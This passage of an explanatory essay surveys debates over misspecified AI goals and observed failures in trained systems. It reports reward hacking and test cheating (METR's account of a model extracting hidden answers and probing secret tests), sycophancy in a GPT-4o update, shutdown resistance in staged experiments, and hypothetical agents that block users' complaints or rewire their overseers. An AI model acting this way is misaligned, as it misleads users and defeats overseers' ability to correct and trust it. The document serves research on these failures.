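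In 2011 Yudkowsky added that even a million training examples wouldn't guarantee a good enough network, because the simplest boundary around all the smiling examples might also include something nobody had thought to photograph. Even if the engineers excluded every picture and doll, the AI would still fill the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed. A better recogniser therefore fixes only part of the problem, because maximising the number of smiles is the wrong goal.

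Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw, so at least one capable researcher has published a design with a failure that looks obvious in hindsight. But Yudkowsky criticized the design long before anyone could have built it, and a defender of the objection could say that competent engineering is supposed to catch flaws at that stage.

### Loosemore's argument

Loosemore went further than Hibbard and argued that machines like this couldn't exist. His main target is an example from a 2012 *New Yorker* article by Gary Marcus, in which a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. He also discusses a version from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which an AI rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. His argument goes roughly as follows:

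1. An AI that nobody can stop must be extremely intelligent.
2. An AI that intelligent knows it can make mistakes. Many of its abstract concepts have no clear boundaries, and its probabilities may be wrong. It also has to cut its searches short, so a conclusion can depend on where it happened to stop.
3. Its programmers tell it that the drip is not what they meant by happiness. This is strong evidence that a design error has led it to a bad conclusion.
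4. The AI goes ahead anyway. Loosemore infers that it must have a built-in rule never to question a conclusion once it has reached one, which he calls the *Doctrine of Logical Infallibility*.
5. The AI now knows that it is fallible and acts as though it were infallible, which is incoherent.

*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version he posted on LessWrong, adds a sixth step. If the AI ignores overwhelming evidence about the drip, it has presumably done the same throughout its "childhood", in which case it could never have become superintelligent.

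Loosemore blames a style of design in which explicit statements represent the world and the AI maximises a single expected utility. Nobody has built such a system with general abilities close to a human's. He prefers what he calls *swarm relaxation*, in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. No single badly worded goal could ruin the whole system. He thinks human minds work this way, so he counts about seven billion working examples.

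In later discussion he argued that such a system would do something monstrous only if thousands of constraints failed independently at the same time. He is right if the constraints are independent. If each of 1,000 constraints has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 100 will be wrong, and the chance that most of them are wrong is negligible. But if the system learned all 1,000 from the same source, such as what people say when they seem pleased, and that source has a 10% chance of being misleading, there is also a 10% chance that most of the constraints are wrong together. Ruth's robot had this problem with the newspapers she moved on five evenings, because all five pieces of evidence depended on the same false assumption.

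Loosemore also has a fair complaint about how people use these examples. The examples are supposed to show that an AI could go badly wrong even if its makers did their best to make it benevolent. A critic can't defend an example by supposing that the makers left out an easy safeguard, because that would show only that a machine can be designed to fail.

### Understanding what people mean and acting on it

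Most of Loosemore's critics rejected the inference in his fourth step. One LessWrong reply, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, said that the AI with the drip would listen to the protests and correctly conclude that its programmers now regarded its goal as a mistake. It would still act largely as before, because its goal was to make people happy, not to do what its programmers wanted.

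Another commenter explained this with two definitions of benevolence. B001 is the definition the programmers write, and B002 is what people mean by the word. An AI that maximises B001 can learn everything about B002 and still have no reason to switch to maximising B002.

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the general point in 2013 in answer to an earlier statement of Loosemore's view. Programmers have to write the AI's first goal before they or the AI understand human values well. By the time the AI does understand them, that goal already determines what it does with its knowledge. If the programmers added an instruction to become friendly once the AI knows what friendliness is, they would have to write that in code too, with some test of what counts as friendly. If the test were slightly wrong, the AI would turn itself into something that passed the test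 without being friendly.

We can check this reply on two versions of Ruth's robot, both 99% sure that she wants her newspapers.

| | Value of recycling | Value of shelving | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its goal is fixed as "bare" | 5 | 2 | Recycles |
| It weighs "bare" and "keep" by their probabilities | −9.85 | 3.98 | Shelves |

The first robot's calculation doesn't use the 99% figure. That robot is easy to program, has no false beliefs and doesn't contradict itself, so Bensinger is right that an intelligent machine can know what people want and do something else. This refutes Loosemore's claim that such a machine would be incoherent.

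The second robot is a value learner, so what it knows about Ruth does change what it does. But Bensinger's reply still applies to its observation model. Suppose this robot reads in a psychology book that people often move things to wipe under them. If its designers kept its general knowledge separate from the model it uses to interpret Ruth, it will still treat every newspaper she moves as evidence that she wants it. The delivery robot with two separate models of people failed for a similar reason. One participant in the debate said the danger depends on whether the same software both works out what people value and carries out the plans.

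Bensinger's argument establishes only a possibility, and a later critic complained that he should have written "might not care" instead of "doesn't care". Bensinger also gave reasons to expect trouble, including that more people were working on making AI capable than on making it friendly, and that intelligence is useful for almost any goal while friendliness is useful for hardly any. These are reasons to worry about what people will build, but they don't follow from his argument about what is possible.

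Loosemore eventually changed his position. A commenter distinguished an AI that does something stupid because it thinks the action is right from one that sees the action is stupid and does it anyway. Loosemore replied that he had meant something close to the second all along. He also granted that certain planning mechanisms "absolutely would" produce the behaviour he had criticised, but he wasn't worried, because he expected such a system to behave incoherently throughout its development and so never learn enough to outsmart people.

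The objection is a prediction about engineering, which is weaker than a proof of incoherence. The robot with the fixed goal recycles newspapers very competently, and having the wrong goal doesn't make it worse at learning. The prediction has some force for failures that appear early, while people can still switch the machine off, but none for the smiling-faces AI, which seems to work well until it is too powerful to stop.

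### Asking the programmers first

Loosemore also asked why engineers wouldn't add a check that makes the AI ask its programmers, before acting, whether a plan is what they meant. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might achieve more by rewiring their brains than by changing the code. Loosemore thought this absurd, because an AI that has to check before acting would have to ask people about the rewiring first. He concluded that Yudkowsky had implicitly ranked efficiency above every other directive, and so had "designed this hypothetical machine to fail".

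The objection and Yudkowsky's example concern different checks. If the AI maximises the programmers' satisfaction, and honest changes to the code would bring it to 6 out of 10 while rewiring the programmers would bring it to 10, the AI rewires them. If every action instead needs the programmers' approval in advance, rewiring needs it too, and they will refuse, however satisfied they would be afterwards. A competent designer would require prior approval, and Yudkowsky's example doesn't count against that design.

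But the condition has its own problems. An AI that can choose its words might ask permission for a "long-term wellbeing programme" without mentioning the drip. The designers have to specify what counts as an honest question and what counts as an action, and asking about every small action would take far too much of people's time.

### What language models changed

Bensinger assumed that programmers would write the goal before the AI understood people. Language models instead learn a great deal about what people mean from text before developers train them to be assistants. Developers can therefore use instructions and examples that the model already understands, and don't need to define friendliness in code. This means Bensinger's argument from timing doesn't apply directly to language models. A weaker version still applies, because the same good behaviour in training can come from different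 motives, and a model that understands people could have any of them. Researchers need experiments on trained systems to find out which motives training produces.

Much of the argument over whether these models make the older failure cases obsolete concerns a story in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't reach her. You have an Outcome Pump, a time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome happens. It doesn't understand English, so you select your mother from a photograph and set it to favour outcomes in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

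Many readers took this as a prediction that machines would lack common sense. Language models do have a good deal of it, and a current one wouldn't recommend blowing up the building. Matthew Barnett made a more careful criticism in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He agreed that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had never thought it would be hard to get an AI to *understand* human values. But he said they had expected it to be hard to *specify* those values, which means having an explicit function that people can consult about how good any outcome is, and to get an AI to *care* about that function's output.

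As evidence, Barnett cited a 2017 talk in which Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. In the same talk, he said that most of the critical work was in designing a good value-learning process and correctly connecting the machine's maximising part to it. Barnett thought GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had made the specification look much easier, because people could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's. He expected later models to serve as an adequate "human value function", but he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

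One of Yudkowsky's colleagues had acknowledged that the two of them didn't expect AI to become so good with language so early. Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never thought superintelligences would find it hard to model reality. In May 2024 he added a note to the top of his essay, saying that the example is about how much information it takes to describe human values, not about an AI. That amount matters for what people would have to get a superintelligence to want, not for what it could predict or understand.

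The note is consistent with the story, since the Outcome Pump has no intelligence and can't take instructions in words. A language model that understands the wish therefore doesn't refute the essay. But the note doesn't address Barnett's argument, because he had already granted the point about understanding. He also accepts that human values are complex, and thinks this mainly shows that an AI has to learn them because nobody could write them all down. That is the usual reason for building a value learner, so the burning building is a good argument against hand-written goals but a weak one against value learning.

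People still dispute whether a language model's judgments are good enough for a machine to maximise. Some of Barnett's readers objected that these judgments are only a proxy for what people value. Suppose a model wrongly rates one plan in a million as wonderful. Someone who uses it to choose among ten plans will meet such a mistake about once in 100,000 tries. A machine that searches ten million plans will find about ten, and it will choose one of them because they have the highest ratings. The tiny smiling faces example fails in the same way. Barnett's evidence comes from asking GPT-4 questions, so it doesn't show whether the model's judgments would stay reliable under that kind of search. But designers don't have to build such a search. They could have the model judge only plans that people would recognise as ordinary.

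An AI might also be safe without sharing all of human morality. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that the most important motivations are those that make an AI refuse opportunities to go rogue, and that these concern its actions more than long-term outcomes. Such an AI wouldn't need to answer Yudkowsky's question about whether saving your mother would be worth the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue. The essay acknowledges that this doesn't answer every standard worry, but it does suggest that Yudkowsky's conclusion is strongest for a machine like the Pump, which considers every possible way to reach an outcome and has no rules about which to use.

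### Rewards written in code

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, argues that literal-minded failures will return. In his view, language models mostly behave sensibly because they learn to write what people would write, and pick up human habits and desires in the process. He illustrates this with partly made-up figures for a hard mathematical proof, which an untrained model would produce correctly with probability $10^{-50}$. Training on human text raises the probability to 0.1%, training on human feedback raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning on computer-checkable answers raises it to 30%. Measured in factors of ten, imitating human text accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5, or about 95% of the improvement, though Byrnes says 99%.

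Byrnes expects a future kind of AI to learn by reinforcement alone. If such an AI sees a man called Ahmed queueing for ice cream, it learns how to get ice cream, but it doesn't start wanting to queue or to be like Ahmed. Its desires come from its reward function, which engineers write in code. He concedes that the models of 2025 generally seem nice, though he thinks reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has already made them lie and cheat more.

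Teachers of reinforcement learning still use the old examples. Benjamin Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) introduce misspecified rewards with King Midas, whose genie turns everything he touches into gold, including his food and daughter.

Byrnes found a current proposal to test in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton predict that AI will soon learn mostly from its own interactions with the world. They object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, where a rater decides whether an action is good without seeing what it leads to, because an agent trained this way can't discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They prefer *grounded rewards*, which come from the environment, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels. People can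 also supply them, for example by saying whether a cake was tasty after eating it.

An agent that maximised one such signal wouldn't be much use as a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton sketch a way for users to guide the reward. A neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user can then say how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network. The system therefore optimises the user's feedback at the top level and the grounded signals below it.

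They say this would often let people correct a bad reward gradually. For example, if people showed concern that an agent was making too many paperclips, the network could change the agent's reward before the agent used up all of the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system. They acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and that agents which act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

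In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in this way, but he expects the plan in "The Era of Experience" for controlling it to fail. An agent with the fitness reward could force the user to exercise forever under threat of death, attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or drug the user to increase hours of sleep. Byrnes says these examples simplify the proposal by leaving out the user's feedback.

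Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent earns one point for every thousand steps and one for every hour of sleep. Honest coaching earns 8 + 7 = 15 points a day, and the paint shaker earns 100 + 7 = 107. Without feedback, the agent uses the shaker. With feedback, the user complains after a day, the network stops counting false steps, and the agent goes back to coaching. After ten days the agent has earned 107 + 9 × 15 = 242 points, and the user has lost one day of accurate figures. The gradual correction that Silver and Sutton describe works in this case.

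If the agent foresees the complaint and can keep it from reaching the network, it earns 10 × 107 = 1,070 points over the ten days, 828 more than if the complaint got through. Byrnes worries most about this case. Reinforcement learning engineers already deal with bad rewards by watching the agent, switching it off, changing something and trying again. He thinks this will keep working for some time, until an agent plans well enough to treat the engineers' corrections as another obstacle.

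Silver and Sutton could reply that the agent's overall objective is the user's feedback, an interpretation they mention in a footnote. Blocking a complaint would then gain the agent nothing unless it made the user report more satisfaction. But if honest coaching gets a satisfaction rating of 7 out of 10 and flattering, false figures get 9, the agent falsifies the figures. The delivery robot has the same fault, and the same repair would help here, which is to treat the rating as evidence of what the user wants. The sketch neither includes this repair nor rules it out.

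### Replies to Byrnes

One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway, because they can't get extreme capabilities from agents that cheat. Byrnes expected companies to train away the dishonesty of the language model o3 by ordinary trial and error, since they could see it happening. But he, like Silver and Sutton, was writing about systems in which reinforcement learning plays a much larger part than in o3. Another commenter thought patches would work in every case people tested and then fail in a more extreme one.

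Another reader questioned whether training would produce an agent that plans to get reward. It might instead produce a collection of learned attractions and aversions, as many human values seem to be. Byrnes said his argument doesn't depend on this, because an agent can be ruthless either as a means to reward or because ruthlessness has come to seem right to it. He added that an agent that never stops learning soon gets used to any new situation, so its old habits won't protect people for long. He made an exception for irreversible actions and for situations the agent deliberately avoids.

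The same reader pointed out that a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that gave them the feeling of having solved the Riemann hypothesis. Some way of learning must therefore produce minds that don't always cheat their own rewards. Another reader gave the example of a captured revolutionary who dies under torture rather than reveal a secret. Byrnes answered that people have an innate drive to be liked and admired, so keeping the secret is rewarding too. He thinks programmers might one day give an AI similar social drives, but nobody yet knows how to write them. If he is right, the problem is the particular reward that Silver and Sutton suggest, and reinforcement learning could be safe with a better one.

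### Caricature or fair test

To answer the objection that nobody would build such a system, a critic needs to show that someone has proposed the design and that the critic has tested its best version. Some failure cases meet these requirements much better than others.

| Failure case | Who proposed the design | Whether it tests the best version |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny smiling faces | Hibbard, in 2001 | Yes for the recogniser alone, but not with a rule that people must approve every action first |
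| Dopamine drip | Nobody in particular; Marcus made up the computer as an example | There is no design to test beyond the goal of maximising pleasure |
| Burning building | Nobody; Yudkowsky uses it to show how complex human values are | Doesn't apply |
| Step counter on a paint shaker | Silver and Sutton, in 2025 | Only after adding the user's feedback |

The last case is the hardest to dismiss, because its designers are plainly competent and one of them, Silver, is now building an agent that learns from experience at a company he started, Ineffable Intelligence. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin announce that the investment firm Sequoia is backing the company, and say that its system will discover all knowledge from its own experience, with "No pre-training". The announcement shows that a leading researcher is trying to build the kind of agent Byrnes is worried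 about, though an investor's announcement isn't good evidence of how the system will work, and it doesn't show that the company will use the reward scheme from the paper. People can be very good at building capable systems without being good at foreseeing how they will go wrong.

A critic can test the best version of a design only if somebody has written it down. Loosemore wanted his opponents to discuss systems with massive numbers of constraints, but he acknowledged that nobody had built a complete AI of this kind. He also didn't specify which constraints would prevail in a conflict. Without such a rule, defenders of the design can dismiss any bad result as something an intelligent system wouldn't do.

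Silver and Sutton give more detail but leave several choices open, including whether the user's satisfaction is the goal itself or evidence about the goal. A fair critic should consider both readings. If satisfaction is the goal, the agent gains by flattering the user with false figures. If it is evidence, the agent gains nothing from flattery as long as it correctly models how flattered people answer, but the designers still have to write that model.

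## Comparing failures on paper with trained systems

Several failures that critics first described as hypothetical cases have since appeared in systems that learn from human judgement, mostly in milder forms. Others haven't appeared, in some cases because nobody has built a system that could fail in that way. Two of the earliest observed failures, from 2017 and 2019, would have sounded contrived if a critic had proposed them.

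### A hand that seemed to hold a ball

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without giving them the score. Instead, the agents learned from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of one- to two-second clips. With 700 comparisons, agents did nearly as well on the robot tasks as agents trained on the real score. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

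OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes another robot that was supposed to grasp a ball but instead put its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The robot could have learned to block the camera's view without planning to. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that an untrained hand succeeds in 10% of its attempts to grasp the ball and 80% of its attempts to block the view, and that raters approve of either result 90% of the time. Trying to grasp the ball then earns approval 9% of the time and trying to block the view earns it 72% of the time, so reinforcement learning will favour blocking the view.

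The fault was in the observation model, which assumed that a rater's choice depends on how good the behaviour is, plus random error. The researchers allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, but this doesn't help when a camera angle misleads every rater in the same way. Soares's AI that abandons a friend and reports that all is well exploits the same gap between what people see and what happens.

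OpenAI added thick white lines to the picture so that raters could judge depth. This fixed the grasping task, but the general cause remained because the reward still depended on how things looked. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the trick occurred. The case shows that an AI can find a way to fool raters by trial and error, but not that it would set out to deceive them.

Christiano and colleagues also tested collecting all the comparisons at the start. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score, so the same volley repeated indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of what matters in Pong because it was trained only on early play. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

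### One wrong sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports a stranger failure at OpenAI. Researchers were training a language model to continue passages from books in a cheerful way. People chose the most positive of four continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices. To keep the text readable, the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the original language model. With both parts in place, the ideal result is

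$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is the original model's probability of writing continuation $y$ after passage $x$, $r$ is the reward, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the text closer to the original model's.

Then somebody reorganised the code and accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model was trained to produce the worst-rated text while still writing natural English. In the formula, the net effect is that $r$ becomes $-r$ and nothing else changes. Some invented numbers, with $\beta = 1$, show how much difference this makes.

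| Continuation | Original probability | Reward | Probability after correct training | Probability after the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 30% | 2 | 76% | 0.2% |
| Neutral | 69.9% | 0 | 24% | 3.1% |
| Obscene | 0.1% | −10 | almost 0 | 96.7% |

Gibberish might get a reward of −10 too, but its original probability is so tiny that it would stay rare.

The instructions had told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when it was continuing an innocent passage. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a training run that was going wrong, just as workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop the line.

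The reward model hadn't misjudged anything, so this was a coding error, not a design flaw. If a critic had put such an error into a story about a dangerous AI, people would have said that nobody could be so careless. Still, the case shows that a value learner that has learned what people find most offensive needs only one wrong sign to produce it. Mindermann and Armstrong had made a related point a year earlier, when they showed that a reversed account of someone's preferences is almost as simple as the correct one.

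The same project had a less obvious failure that wasn't caused by a bug. The researchers also trained models to summarise texts, and raters preferred the results to summaries written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. The models had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for the posts and 98% of the time for the articles. Copied sentences usually stay true, and when the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate. But the researchers had wanted summaries in the model's own words. They suspected that raters favoured copied sentences partly because these are quick to check, so the ratings may have reflected ease of checking as well as quality.

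### Pushing too hard on a learned score

A reward model will make some mistakes, and an AI trained to score highly on it is rewarded when those mistakes raise its score. If training goes on long enough, the AI's answers can get worse while their scores keep rising. This is called *reward-model over-optimisation*, a case of Goodhart's law.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its score, the *gold score*, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, the *proxies*, on most of those labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

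The researchers then optimised against each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores gradually change the language model itself. Either way, the distance from the original model is $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n sampling, KL is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If the gold score starts at zero, it closely follows

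$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ mostly reflects how much the gold score gains at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's mistakes reduce that gain. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the previous formula.) Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls.

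The next table uses invented values: $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.2$, and a proxy score that rises by 1.2 for each unit of $d$.

| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.28 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 1.16 |
| 10 million | 3.89 | 4.67 | 0.86 |

Developers who saw only the proxy score would think the answers kept improving down the table, even though the answers in the last row would be worse than the best of ten.

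Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the gold scores well when they tested it on up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they were more robust to optimisation. Training proxies on more data also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. The researchers were surprised that using a larger language model didn't worsen over-optimisation, though they compared only two sizes.

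Random noise can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose a proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Then an answer that scores two points above the mean on the proxy will, on average, score one point above the mean on the gold score. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores therefore raises the average gold score by less than the proxy suggests, but never lowers it. For the gold score to fall, the proxy has to be wrong in a particular direction on unusual answers. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, and the proxy might then keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues thought errors of this kind were mainly responsible.

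Their experiment leaves out two things that matter in the failure cases on paper. The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the experiment could not include a rater who misjudges what happened, as with the hand and the ball. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and the researchers warned that their formulas may not hold once models can. The experiment therefore did not test the kind of failure in Christiano's story about an AI that tampers with cameras.

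### What newer experiments add

If the trouble is a proxy trained on too little data, developers could collect more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much this would help. In their simplified model, the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with spread $\sigma$. The average improvement over the original model is then at most about

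$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The logarithm appears because comparisons can only help someone choose among the answers they cover, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%. Developers can also use the formula to decide how hard to optimise. If $K$ is much smaller than $\log(pM)$, they waste some of their data, and if it is much larger, they risk over-optimising.

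To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the formula's $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. A curve based on plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the two curves fit almost equally well for that proxy. The data favour the formula more clearly for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. No human judges took part. The researchers only selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written, so they did not test the formula on a model that changes during training.

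In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall in a current training method. A cheap language model checks each answer against a list of criteria, such as whether it is well organised, and the share of criteria it marks as met becomes the reward. They used this method to train an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Every 20 training steps, the cheap judge and a much stronger one marked the model's answers to questions from a different test.

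Both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600. The fall was steeper on science questions, from about 67% to about 46%. The weaker judge's score kept rising, to 72%, and the gap between the two judges grew from 29 to 44 points.

The stronger judge is also a language model and can be wrong. Yang and colleagues answer that a judge that is always too harsh would lower the whole curve, but wouldn't make it start falling while the other curve rises. They admit that this doesn't rule out a judge whose errors change with the answers. They also found that the model's answers became repetitive and template-like late in training, which supports their reading.

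Their remedy is to leave out a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that the same trick doesn't earn a reward every time. On the science questions, leaving out about half the criteria reduced the fall from 21.5 points to 16.4, which is a useful improvement but still leaves most of the fall.

Not every flawed proxy produces this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that rates every answer a fixed amount too high. It still ranks answers perfectly, so choosing by it does no harm. Under other conditions the true score can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Someone who uses over-optimisation as a failure case therefore needs to say which answers the proxy overrates and why training would lead to them. Developers can't avoid the problem just by doing without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward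 Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences, sometimes before the model has finished its first pass through the training data.

### Flattery in a released product

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

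The update made several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. On paper this is a familiar failure, in which a system trained on people's satisfaction learns to please them instead of helping them.

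OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But the trial also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to do well in it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the test and trial results over their impression, and later called this the wrong decision.

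OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for its models discourage it. But its release process did not include a test for flattery. This is direct evidence against the claim that competent designers will avoid any failure that is easy to foresee.

The evidence about the cause is weaker. OpenAI published its account a week after the release and called it an early assessment. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, and the company doesn't quantify how much the ratings contributed or how much more flattering the model became. Nothing in the account suggests that the model was trying to influence its own future training. People also noticed the problem within days and reversed the update, much as Silver and Sutton expect people to correct a bad reward.

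### Cheating on tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had a different problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It usually reports a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what was in the secret tests.

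The result depends almost entirely on how the cheating is counted.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

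This is clear evidence that a capable model will sometimes pursue a score instead of the task the score is meant to measure. It is weaker evidence about value learning, because the scores came from automatic tests rather than people's judgements. METR thinks the wording of its instructions can affect how much a model cheats. It worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

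Cheating might matter less if it were limited to tests. In 2025, Anthropic studied whether reward hacking learned in training can have wider effects. The egregious misalignment already seen in some production training environments suggests that it can, but we can't tell from this whether GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating had a similar effect.

### A larger test of assistance games

The failures so far come from systems that maximise a score. Assistance games are supposed to avoid many of them. Laidlaw and colleagues built a Minecraft assistant that is a much harder test of the method than earlier toy problems, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid.

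*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lists this assistant among methods that work well in practice, but notes that nobody had found a learning method that provably plays assistance games optimally. Finding the best pair of strategies is computationally intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing.

When an assistant helps a player build a house well, we learn that it can infer a goal if its model of people is good enough. But we again learn little about fully updated deference, the worry that the AI will stop accepting correction once it is confident of the goal. To test this, researchers would need to give an assistant a wrong model of the player, let it grow confident, and then have the player try to overrule it. The stakes would also have to be high enough for the assistant to gain something by resisting.

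### The dispute over staged demonstrations

Researchers sometimes create a situation in which a model could misbehave and watch what it does, rather than waiting for a failure to happen. Critics say these staged demonstrations reveal more about the situation than about the model.

For example, Palisade Research gave models a simple task and warned them that their machine might shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism and carried on. The original post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, describes tests of several wordings of the warning. In the strongest, models were told that they "must" allow the shutdown and that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced the resistance but didn't end it in OpenAI's reasoning models.

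In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined the same situation with its own company's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and read the model's written reasoning. The team concludes that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main job. When the team told the model plainly that allowing the shutdown came first, it stopped resisting. If Gemini had prioritized its own survival over its instructions, a clearer instruction shouldn't have made so much difference.

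A later version of the shutdown research, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. It confirms that the models differed greatly and that wording mattered. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, which is where developers put standing instructions.

Both sides can be right about the models they describe. Ambiguity explains Gemini's behaviour well, because the behaviour stopped when the ambiguity was removed, but it doesn't adequately explain the behaviour of any model that kept resisting after being told which instruction took priority.

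A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* objected to the word "ambiguity" even for Gemini. On this view, the model infers that avoiding shutdown would help with its task, but this reason isn't strong enough to override an explicit order. The strength of the reason is what matters, because more training on long tasks might increase it. Finding a prompt that overrides the reason doesn't measure its strength.

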